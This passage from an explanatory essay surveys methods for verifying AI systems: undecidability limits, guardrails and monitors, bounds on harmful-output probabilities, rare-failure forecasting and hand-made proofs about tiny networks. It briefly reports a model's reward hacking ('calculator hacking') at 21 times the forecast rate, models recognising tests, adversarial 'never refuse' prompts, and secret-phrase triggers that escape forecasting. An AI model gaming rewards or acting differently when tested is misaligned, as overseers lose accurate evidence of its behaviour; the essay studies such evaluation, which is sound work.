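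The boundary is part of the definition of acceptable behaviour, so a checker can use it to choose better inputs than those. A single test at 0.05 gives the right verdict on every system except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's bound applies only if somebody places the boundary after the checker has chosen its inputs.

A checker that reads the threshold needs no tests, so it is sound, complete and fast on the example meant to show that no checker can be all three. Agarwal's definition of a checker doesn't forbid reading the threshold, but the proof assumes that the verdict depends only on the outputs the checker has observed.

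The same assumption undermines the claim that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal says the limit on observation would remain even if NP-complete problems had fast solutions. But the result that Sälzer and Lange repaired implies that such solutions would give a fast, sound and complete checker for linear properties of ReLU networks, and the checker's verdicts would cover infinitely many inputs. Reluplex's proof of φ₃ already covers infinitely many encounters, because the program works from the weights.

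Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but for the whole square they guaranteed an output of only 0.0002 or more. Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap the theorem predicts, but it looks more like the usual looseness of interval bounds. With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. A computer could check every piece and either prove the property or find a counterexample.

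The argument is much stronger for a checker that really can't see the parameters. An outside auditor who can only send prompts is in this position, but a developer who holds the weights is not. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026; the lead author is a different Agarwal) points out that a sound black-box checker may need about as many queries as there are possible inputs, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. The paper therefore restricts the claim to a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that match a certain pattern.

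The three-way conflict between soundness, completeness and speed therefore remains for ReLU networks, but it comes from NP-hardness and applies only to the worst case.

### Proofs about particular programs

These theorems rule out a checker that handles every system in a large class, but they leave open proofs about individual systems. For example, Rice's theorem covers all programs, including one that just prints "hello" and stops, yet it is easy to prove that this program never prints a donor's name.

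A more impressive case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware), for which Klein and colleagues published a formal verification in 2009. Amer and colleagues cite seL4 to point out that a proof about one system is not a procedure for deciding whether every program is correct. Klein and colleagues needed only the proof. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking a finished one is a mechanical task that always ends.

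Some safe programs will nevertheless have no proof of safety. A computer can list all the proofs in a formal system, so if every safe program had a proof, this procedure would eventually confirm each of them. Amer and colleagues show that no procedure can do that. A programmer who can't find a proof can rewrite the program until they find one. Developers of a trained network are much less able to do this, because they don't write its parameters. So although seL4 is a good counterexample to the claim that undecidability makes verification pointless, it is rather weak evidence that anyone could verify a language model.

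### Exact guards and monitors

Amer and colleagues also ask what the theorems imply for guardrails, the filters that developers put around a language model. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as an algorithm that blocks or passes each output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes all others.

By the main theorem, a model that can produce any finite string has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable. This holds because an algorithm that recognises forbidden strings can serve as the guard, and an exact guard is itself such an algorithm.

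A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would take a harmful action when run is undecidable, as is a ban on all false statements of arithmetic. If a policy is undecidable, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the infinitely many wrongly blocked strings may hardly ever come up. A guard could approve a long list of permitted outputs and block everything else. For any given pattern of use, some finite list is long enough to make wrongful blocking as rare as one likes, although no general method can compile such lists for an undecidable policy. If a guard lets some forbidden outputs through, a low average error rate is little reassurance, because an attacker will look for those outputs.

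Exact enforcement is sometimes possible even when the general policy is undecidable. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many strings are forbidden, so an exact guard exists, but Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can construct it from the length limit alone. If every program that the model writes stops within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, the guard can run the program in isolation and check its behaviour.

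The more practical option is to monitor a program's actions and block a harmful one just before it happens. This avoids having to predict harm from the program's text, which no checker can always do. The charity, for example, could have a monitor block every request its assistant makes to read the donor records. This rule is exact as long as every request passes through the monitor and the monitor can block it.

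It may also be too blunt. If the assistant needs the donor records to send out receipts, for example, any harm comes from what it writes after reading them. The monitor then has to judge text, which was the original difficulty. For rules about the meaning or effect of text, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker, instead of demanding that an output never occur.

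### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary feedforward network already does this, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is L bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a function that decides whether the output is acceptable.

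That makes the question decidable, but trying every input is usually impractical. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network were 32 bits, the checker would have to try 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸.

Melo and colleagues go on to say that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable too, but this is true only if the inputs are also limited. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and print a donor's name if P has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but whether it ever prints the name depends on whether P halts, and no general checker can decide this for every P. Amer and colleagues use much the same construction to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every guard, whether it is sound.

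An easier suggestion is to run the judge while the system is in use and replace any output it rejects with a default answer known to pass. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to verify the network. Users will sometimes get a useless default answer, and every reply takes more computation. The main difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. The charity would need a program that recognises every indirect way of identifying a donor.

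The guarantee can fail for agents. A language model that stops after a fixed number of words may run inside a loop with no limit, and a judge that approves each reply separately has not assessed the replies' combined effect. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the whole system, such as a step counter that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave.

Every real computer has finite memory, so all its properties are decidable in principle, but Melo and colleagues argue that this is no use to an engineer. One megabit of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and a machine that could work through them all would have to be far larger than the one it was checking, and would itself be unchecked. They suggest designing systems so that the number of possible states is closer to 2⁸⁰. They also stress that halting does not make such a system aligned, and that the same methods could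 produce one that provably misbehaves.

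## A language model checked one prompt at a time

A language model usually gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so a forbidden answer is seldom strictly impossible, and the practical question is how probable it is. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt has a given property.

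The researchers have since revised the work and applied BEAVER to models of up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times the size of VGGNet-16 from the verification contest. BEAVER can handle models this large because it runs them in the normal way and uses the probabilities they assign to each possible next word, without analysing the weights.

### A token tree with three words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

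Suppose the charity's assistant can output only the words "sorry", "maybe" and "Smith", and somebody asks it who gave the largest gift. The donor is Smith, so an answer passes if it doesn't contain "Smith". Before the first forward pass, the probability of passing could be anything from 0 to 1.

The first pass gives probabilities of 0.60 for "sorry", 0.25 for "maybe", 0.06 for "Smith" and 0.09 for an immediate end. An empty answer passes the check, so the lower bound rises to 0.09. An answer that starts with "Smith" fails however it continues, so the upper bound drops to 0.94.

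BEAVER then extends the most probable unfinished answer, which is "sorry". The model ends the answer there with probability 0.8, so the complete answer "sorry" has probability 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the lower bound rises to 0.57. The program continues in the same way:

| Pass | Answer extended | Complete, passes | Contains "Smith" | Newly unfinished | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0.09 | 0.06 | "sorry" 0.60, "maybe" 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.94 |
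| 2 | "sorry" | 0.48 | 0.03 | "sorry maybe" 0.06, "sorry sorry" 0.03 | 0.57 to 0.91 |
| 3 | "maybe" | 0.10 | 0.10 | "maybe sorry" 0.05 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| 4 | "sorry maybe" | 0.03 | 0.03 | none | 0.70 to 0.78 |

After four passes, the probability that the assistant leaks the name is certain to be between 0.22 and 0.30. The gap of 0.08 is the combined probability of "maybe sorry" and "sorry sorry", which are still unfinished. The user sets a tolerance, and the program stops when no unfinished answer has a probability above it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the program would stop after these four passes.

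Suresh and colleagues prove that, among methods that extend one answer at a time, always extending the most probable unfinished answer needs the fewest forward passes to reach any given tolerance. The number of passes equals the number of unfinished answers whose probability exceeds the tolerance.

BEAVER can reject an unfinished answer only if no continuation could make it satisfy the rule. An answer that has leaked a name, for example, breaks a rule against leaking names however it continues. But if the rule is that the answer must be a full date, "2024" fails and "2024-10-15" passes. For rules like that, BEAVER has to wait until the answer is complete.

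Real models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, so in the experiments BEAVER kept at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step. It included the probability of the rest in the upper bound, as if every answer that continued with one of them would pass. This loosens the bounds but keeps them valid.

### Results for five models

Suresh and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each. Every prompt included adversarial instructions, such as an order never to refuse.

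- **Privacy:** The prompt listed five people's email addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron and asked for a sixth. An answer failed if it contained any of 3,294 real addresses.
- **Insecure code:** The model had to continue a C or C++ program from just before a line that a benchmark had labelled insecure. An answer failed if it matched one of the benchmark's patterns for insecure code.
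- **Toxicity:** The model had to finish a sentence. An answer failed if Detoxify, an automatic classifier, gave any opening stretch of it a score of at least 0.5.

Answers could be at most 16 tokens long for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. The researchers called a prompt risky if the upper bound on passing was below 0.9, safe if the lower bound was above 0.9, and undecided otherwise. These are the counts for three of the models, in the order risky / safe / undecided:

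| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Checking a prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity, but 3.5 seconds for privacy, where the answers are short and a few of them account for most of the probability.

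A prompt labelled "safe" here may still produce a forbidden answer almost one time in ten, a rate the charity could not accept for donor records.

The researchers also compared BEAVER with a program that draws complete answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, it identified 52 risky toxicity prompts for Gemma, while BEAVER identified 281. This comparison understates how well sampling can work, because the sampling program also had to produce bounds that hold with certainty. The budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough for at least 78 answers. On the average Gemma prompt, more than two-thirds of answers are toxic by Detoxify's standard, so 78 random answers would leave practically no doubt that the rate exceeds 10 per cent. For failures this common, BEAVER's guarantee adds little to an ordinary estimate.

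The guarantee also depends on the machine's arithmetic. Repeating the same check on Qwen3-4B changed between 3 and 6 of the 300 labels, because the software running the model returned slightly different probabilities. This is a milder form of the rounding problem that affects proofs about smaller networks.

### Rare failures and longer answers

A guarantee would be more valuable for rare failures, but BEAVER can't easily provide one. To show that a prompt causes a leak in fewer than one in a thousand answers, it would have to find and check passing answers that together make up 99.9 per cent of the probability. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126. This reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99, but the average gap between the bounds was still 0.15.

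Longer answers make this worse because a model can express the same thing in many ways. Suresh and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, on toxicity prompts. In 301 cases its written reasoning included a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one. A refusal could be worded in so many ways that most wordings had a probability below the tolerance.

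A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by making the model less random. If Qwen3-4B always picks the most probable token, each prompt has only one answer. BEAVER then labels all 300 code prompts, 85 as risky and 215 as safe. These labels apply only when the model runs with that setting.

### Dependence on the property checker

BEAVER accepts any deterministic checker and treats its results as correct. The privacy checker searches for email addresses from a fixed list, so it would miss real addresses that aren't on the list and listed addresses spelled out with "at" and "dot". In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Both counts are valid, but each threshold defines toxicity differently.

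Suresh and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks use the same checkers, so an unreliable checker would undermine those too. That's true, but people may trust a certificate more than a benchmark score, even though the certificate doesn't make the checker any more reliable. The charity would still face the problem that Melo and colleagues had in writing their judge.

### From 300 prompts to all prompts

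The researchers drew their 300 prompts at random from larger collections, so the counts also support statistical claims about those collections. The toxicity collection has 5,000 prompts, made by combining each of 50 unfinished sentences with 100 sets of adversarial instructions. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 90 per cent of the collection is risky for Gemma-3-12B and at least 14 per cent for Qwen3-4B. At least 42 per cent of the privacy collection is risky for each of the five models.

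These certificates can show that a model is dangerous, but they provide little evidence that it is safe. They count undecided prompts as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts could be much higher. Applying the same statistics to the 142 prompts found safe for Qwen3-4B implies that at least about 41 per cent of the toxicity collection is safe for it, in the weak sense above.

Sampling was hardly necessary. On the toxicity task, BEAVER took about four seconds per prompt with 32 prompts running at once, so it could have checked all 5,000 in about six hours.

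There are too many possible prompts to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of exactly 20 tokens. At a billion prompts per second, checking them would take more than 10⁸³ years. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ would remain to be checked.

BEAVER checks one prompt at a time and can't cover a whole region of inputs as Reluplex does, so a result for one prompt guarantees nothing about a slightly different one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewordings can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

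### The 3/n rule

Sampling can support a claim about many prompts at once, as long as the claim allows some failures. Suppose each conversation fails independently with probability p. The chance that n conversations in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

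n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3 per cent.

A tester therefore needs about three million conversations without a failure to show that an assistant fails less than once in a million. One million isn't enough, because a system with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of passing. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4.7 million conversations.

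The rule also implies that a test must be about three times as large as the use it covers. If a model has a billion conversations a day, ruling out an average of one or more failures per day takes about three billion test conversations with no failures. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand failures a day.

Like the charity's estimate, these calculations need a representative sample, and the tester must also recognise every failure. They give an average over all prompts, which can hide a great deal about individual ones. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

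Some of those may be mistakes by the automatic judge that scored the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one hit for 63 per cent of the requests. The judge was probably more accurate than that, since it found harmful answers to only 17.9 per cent of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method gives an estimate for one prompt at a time and requires access to the model's internals.

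### Very reliable software

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of sampling long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to about 114 years.

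They also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had dropped from 0.98 per input after the first bug fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli point out that if joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, engineers who tested for 100 years would probably still see none, and might wrongly conclude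 that the failures were independent. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

The same caution applies to a language model whose answers are checked by a second model. If each misses one leak in a thousand, together they miss one in a million only if their misses are independent. They may not be, because both models may miss the same kinds of leak.

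Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers were in "a terrible bind" and would have to either accept a less demanding target or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many conversations in parallel without waiting for flights. A large company could run three million test conversations, but three trillion would be much harder to run and to make representative.

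### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that no failure occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each prompt came to causing one. It measures each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour, and extrapolates from the ten highest values.

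For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so it would be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore cause the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though none of the 1,000 test prompts may have caused it. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line between log n and −log(−log p), a pattern that statistical theory predicts for the extremes of many distributions.

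They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes little computation, although a model could give the same instructions in other words.

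Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but it is not a guarantee. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. The method would also miss a behaviour triggered only by a secret phrase if prompts without the phrase showed no sign of it. Other researchers try to estimate rare behaviour from the weights, partly to avoid relying on sampled outputs.

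### Forecasts compared with actual use

OpenAI has tested how closely behaviour rates measured before release match those in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply and had the new model write one instead. This makes the prompts realistic and makes it harder for the new model to recognise that it is being tested. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

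The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates the researchers measured after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts usually got the direction right, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (doing what earns a good score in training instead of what the developers wanted). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked seem to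 have mattered less.

The researchers also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear at a rate above about 0.003 per cent, roughly the lowest they could detect. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a higher rate takes 100,000 conversations without the behaviour. A behaviour at that rate would occur 30,000 times a day in a service with a billion daily conversations.

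## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters explained by hand

A sample of a model's answers can show how often it fails but not why. Some researchers therefore try to deduce a network's behaviour from its parameters. They have worked on networks even smaller than those of ACAS Xu to find out what a complete explanation would require.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

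A computer can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. This takes about a minute, Jason Gross told Daniel Filan (2025) in *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. For lists of 20 numbers, the same proof would take at least 64¹⁶ times as long, or more than 10²³ years.

A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. These transformers have a single attention head, a component that scores each number in the list, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information about the numbers. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the number's size. Adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by e¹·²⁴, or about 3.4. In the list 50, 20, 49, 10, the number 50 gets about 77 per cent of the weight, 49 gets 23 per cent,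 and the other two get almost nothing. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 has no larger number.

Many interpretability researchers would stop there. A proof also has to bound how far the real network departs from this description.

### Shorter proofs with looser bounds

The first shortcut works because attention computes an average, so the network's result on a varied list lies roughly between its results on simpler ones. The simpler lists contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For [50, 20, 10, 30], they include [50, 20, 20, 30] and [50, 10, 10, 30]. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, it must be right on the original.

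This reduces 16.8 million lists to a few hundred thousand cases at most. The resulting "cubic" proof guarantees at least 95.3 per cent accuracy. This is below the true accuracy because, after one mistake on a simple list, the proof counts every list that depends on that list as wrong.

Further shortcuts use more of the explanation. Small numbers get hardly any attention, for example, so a proof can assume the worst about all of them together without checking each one. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

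| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without matching shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify one component, with a crude error bound | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Interval bounds on Bollig's network added up the worst cases of two components, even though these can't occur together. "Matching shared inputs" reduces this error. Gross and colleagues moved most of the shared variation into one component before taking worst cases, which doubled the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

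They tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among certain proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention came closer to depending on size alone. Proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this for explanations obtained by any method. A good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound.

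As a safety guarantee, 95.3 per cent is weak. It leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, although it is actually wrong on only about 13,000. It is also an average, and Filan objected that an average is little evidence about rare but very bad failures. Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so one could give the dangerous cases more weight or try to prove that none occurs, but the bounds might be much worse.

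### Errors that a proof can't cancel

Much of the lost accuracy comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several grids of weights. Once the part that represents size is removed, the remainder is small and looks random. The researchers can confirm that it is small by multiplying the grids out, but a shorter proof must bound the remainder in each grid separately and assume that these remainders combine in the worst possible way. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

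The same effect appears with coin tosses. If 100 numbers are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 or −10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for 100. Adding up 100 such sums typically gives a total of around 100, while the worst case is 10,000, and the gap widens with every further layer.

### Later proofs

Gross and colleagues have since applied the method to networks that perform modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and related operations. In the modular addition network, each ReLU unit acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the units together approximate an integral. The proof has to bound the error of that approximation. Gross told Filan that the techniques for bounding matrix errors carried over unchanged, and that the non-linear parts of a network, such as its ReLUs, were the hardest to compress.

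In early 2025 he was also starting work on small language models. He expected that any guarantee would be worthless unless the explanation used nearly as many features as there were texts in the dataset, so the project focused on finding which features interact.

Other researchers have combined interpretability with the verification tools used on small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find parts of image models and prove that these parts agree with the whole model across a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simpler networks that researchers train to imitate parts of a language model in a more readable form. They proved limits on how far these replacements can differ from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence.

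For the language model GPT-2, the difference grew so much in later layers that Ladner and Althoff doubt the readings mean much. Retraining one stand-in cut the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would survive a change of synonyms, perhaps because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to such changes. Their tools also couldn't follow a sentence through the whole model. They checked each layer separately, using a range of inputs built from examples, and this falls far short of a proof about GPT-2's answers.

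### Ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Networks in one family find the position of the second-largest number in a list by reading the numbers one at a time and updating a few hidden units after each.

The smallest of those that the centre analysed has two hidden units and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x and y, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. Rescaling the units makes the network easier to read without changing its answers. After the first number, the units then hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After the second they hold

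p = ReLU(y − a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x))

q = ReLU(−y + c·ReLU(x) − d·ReLU(−x))

where a and d lie between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. The network then computes D = Sq − Pp, where S and P are positive. If D is positive it answers that y is smaller, and if D is negative it answers that x is.

Suppose x is positive. Then p = ReLU(y − ax) and q = ReLU(cx − y), which leaves three cases:

| Value of y | Active units | D | Answer |
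|---|---|---|---|
| below ax | q | S(cx − y), positive | y is smaller (correct) |
| between ax and cx | p and q | (Pa + Sc)x − (P + S)y | depends on the exact weights |
| above cx | p | −P(y − ax), negative | x is smaller (correct) |

Because a is at most 1 and c is at least 1, the first and last answers are right whatever the exact weights. In the middle case, D changes sign where y = kx, with k = (Pa + Sc)/(P + S). A perfect network would have k = 1, and training brought k to within about one part in 2,048 of that. If k were 1.0005, the network would wrongly classify 1.0002 as smaller than 1.

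Negative values of x give three more cases with the same pattern. All the errors therefore lie in two thin wedges beside the line y = x. The centre draws x and y from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely, so the error rate is the wedges' share of a full circle. Each wedge has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the circle's 2π radians, or 1 part in 2π × 2,048, which is about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate measured by running the network.

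Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close. The analysis also shows that the network can be repaired by setting each weight to 1 or −1, keeping its sign. D then equals 2(x − y), and the answer is always right.

### Counting surprise in bits

It's hard to say when an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center proposes a test called surprise accounting, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the test with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates.

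The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs. These feed two halves, whose results go into a final gate. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and the output is "true" for all of them. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads, or 256 bits of surprise. An explanation reduces the surprise that remains, but each coincidence it points out adds some of its own:

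| The explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| that the final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four inputs, so noticing it takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves match or differ in a regular way at 15 places, and noticing this adds 15 bits. The pattern makes the halves somewhat more likely to disagree, but that saves barely enough bits to offset the 15 added.

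The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This holds for seven pairs of gates and takes 7 bits to state. Together with the NOT gates, this pattern makes one half the exact negation of the other, just as "not (A and B)" means "(not A) or (not B)". The final OR gate always receives a statement and its negation, one of which must be true, so the remaining surprise is zero.

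For a trained network, the centre calls an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied, also measured in bits. The ten-parameter network comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for comparing coefficients in the four cases where the network is always right
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each because 2¹¹ = 2,048

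The centre thinks it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of selection, but it has not measured this. The only firm upper limit it mentions is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 if each of the ten weights takes up 32 bits. The test is more useful for exposing bad explanations, such as a list of every case in a deep network, which would contain far more surprise than the weights could account for.

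### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The next network has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It reads three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. The centre again divided the inputs into cases, but used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each one separately. This method estimated the network's accuracy roughly as efficiently as sampling. The centre says that it "more-or-less" understands the network, and it used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

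The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and gives the correct answer 95.3 per cent of the time. It applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, so the researchers looked for units whose function they could recognise rather than examine every combination.

Two of the units keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, the first takes the sum of both, and the second takes ReLU(new number − that sum). If the list begins 3, 7, 5, they hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 7 and 0. The first is therefore the largest number before the latest one, and the second is the amount by which the latest one raised it. (If every number so far is negative, both stay at 0.)

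Three more units use these two to compute differences involving the maximum, and two of these differences leave out one position. In 3, 7, 5, for example, leaving out the 7 lowers the maximum to 5, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 doesn't change it. If leaving out a position lowers the maximum, that position must hold the largest number, and the new maximum is the second-largest. The centre built a network that does this for all ten positions and is 99 per cent accurate.

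The analysis stops after explaining 5 of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate in this way. The trained network can't be a copy of the hand-built one, which uses 22 hidden units, and the researchers haven't matched most of the trained network's units to hand-built ones. Their descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and they haven't worked out how the errors build up over ten steps.

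As a result, they can't deduce the 95.3 per cent accuracy from the weights. A sample of 10,000 random lists estimates this accuracy with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, and takes fewer than 30 million multiplications. The centre has challenged other researchers to match sampling with the same amount of computation, and would consider success a major breakthrough.

People who took up the challenge have described more of the hidden units, mostly by fitting formulas to their observed activity. Paul Christiano, the centre's founder, wrote in a comment on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". Another commenter reported calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, with code that is not public. The result, 0.953019, matched the sampled accuracy to all six decimal places. But sampling would need roughly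 200 billion random lists to determine the sixth decimal place, so the two figures probably came from the same sample. If they did, their agreement is little evidence that the accuracy was correctly calculated from the weights.

### Is proof too strict a standard?

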